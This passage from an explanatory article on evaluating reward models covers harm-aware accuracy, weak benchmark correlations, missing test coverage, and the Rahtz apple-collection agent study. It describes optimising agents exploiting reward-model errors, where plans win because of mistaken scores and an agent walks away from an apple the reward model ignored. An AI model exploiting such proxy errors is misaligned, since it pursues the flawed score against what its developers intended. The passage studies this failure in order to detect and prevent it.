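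Some errors even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer deserves a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.05. A mediocre answer deserves 0.8 and has a probability of 0.5, and all other answers deserve −1. The average reward is then 0, so the formula gives the best answer a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre answer gains probability eight times as fast, and the policy gets stuck on it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.9, the rates become 0.095 and −0.05, and the policy moves directly towards the best answer. A test loss would count this as a squared error of 3.24, even though it speeds up training.

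Shang and colleagues turned this into a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They also tried weighting each test pair by how probable its answers are under the policy, a method related to the density ratios discussed earlier. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the accuracies with the gains in true reward, with another reward model again serving as a proxy for true reward.

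Forgiving harmless errors usually improved the prediction. Weighting answers by probability did not consistently help, but this is weak evidence against exact policy weighting because Shang and colleagues reduced each answer's probability to an average per token. If two 200-token answers have log probabilities of −200 and −300, the first is $e^{100}$ times as likely, but its weight is only 1.6 times as large.

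All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative, even though the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. With only 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation below about 0.56 could plausibly arise by chance, so the individual figures are imprecise. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy is more convincing because similar trends appeared with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as the judge.

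Those accuracies were measured on the training prompts. When Shang and colleagues used RewardBench 2 instead, with preferences relabelled by the same stand-in, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well, and the correlation was negative. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, also questions general benchmarks, because a company's reward model has to reflect the company's own application and policies, such as which requests to refuse. A common ranking may therefore compare models that should behave differently.

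### Reweighting cannot supply missing cases

RewardBench 2 is an example of poor coverage, and giving its categories different weights would not turn its prompts into the training prompts. Suppose the test data represent a fraction $c$ of what the agent will encounter. Its average loss in use is then

$$c\,L_{\text{covered}} + (1-c)\,L_{\text{missing}}.$$

Group weights can correct the mix of cases in the first term, but they can't be used to estimate $L_{\text{missing}}$. In the invented arena, model B's loss is 0.047 with equal weights. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so no squared error can exceed 4 if the predictions stay in that range. If 5% of the frames the robot encounters are unlike anything in the test set, B's average loss in use could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.245, even if the equal weights are exactly right for the rest.

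A group with many examples can also have poor coverage. The frames near a hazard might all show a cliff edge from the front, while the robot often backs towards it. The group's loss, weight and small standard error would not reveal the gap. Density ratios have the same limitation, because an answer that the starting policy never wrote has no test example to reweight.

Optimisation also makes missing cases more likely to matter. The agent in the apple-collection study compared 128 simulated plans every 50 steps, or about 2,300 plans in a full episode. If one plan in 1,000 contained an error large enough to make it win, the agent would have about a 90% chance of meeting at least one such plan in an episode. All the plans in an episode together contained about 230,000 simulated frames, whereas the contractors had rated only about 25,000 for training and testing combined.

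The evidence on how to improve coverage is mixed. Both language-model studies found that prompts matter. Wen and colleagues weakened the correlation for PPO by rewording the test prompts, even when the meaning stayed the same. But replacing the test answers with answers from the language model being trained did not consistently help. The correlation fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-n and rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO. Those answers came from the model before training, and PPO may have moved the policy well away from them.

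### Using group losses to check for known failures

These results show that one test score, balanced or not, is not enough to choose a reward model. They don't show that balancing makes a test loss worse, because none of the studies compared how well balanced and naive losses predict the agent's behaviour. They also don't count against using a group loss to look for a particular fault. In the drawer experiment described earlier, Robometer could hardly tell wrong-drawer runs from successes, and training on its scores produced more wrong-drawer runs.

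The apple-collection study had similar cases. In one episode, the agent turned around and walked away from an apple in view. Rahtz and colleagues checked its rejected plans and found that it had considered going to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it. A high loss on similar test frames could have revealed this fault beforehand. A low loss would have ruled out only this fault, since other failures came from the simulator, in which apples shimmered in and out of existence.

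Some inaccurate reward models train good policies, so a high group loss is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the agent will fail. In the arena, model A's loss near hazards is a good reason not to let a robot use it near a cliff, but B's lower loss doesn't show that a robot trained on B would be safe there.

Rahtz and colleagues got their clearest signal by exploring the simulator by hand while watching a graph of the predicted reward. They could check, for instance, whether the reward model responded to the apple behind the closed gate. This method was too slow for comparing large numbers of models. A developer could instead save the most revealing situations as labelled clips, group the clips by kind, and automatically calculate each group's loss for every new reward model.
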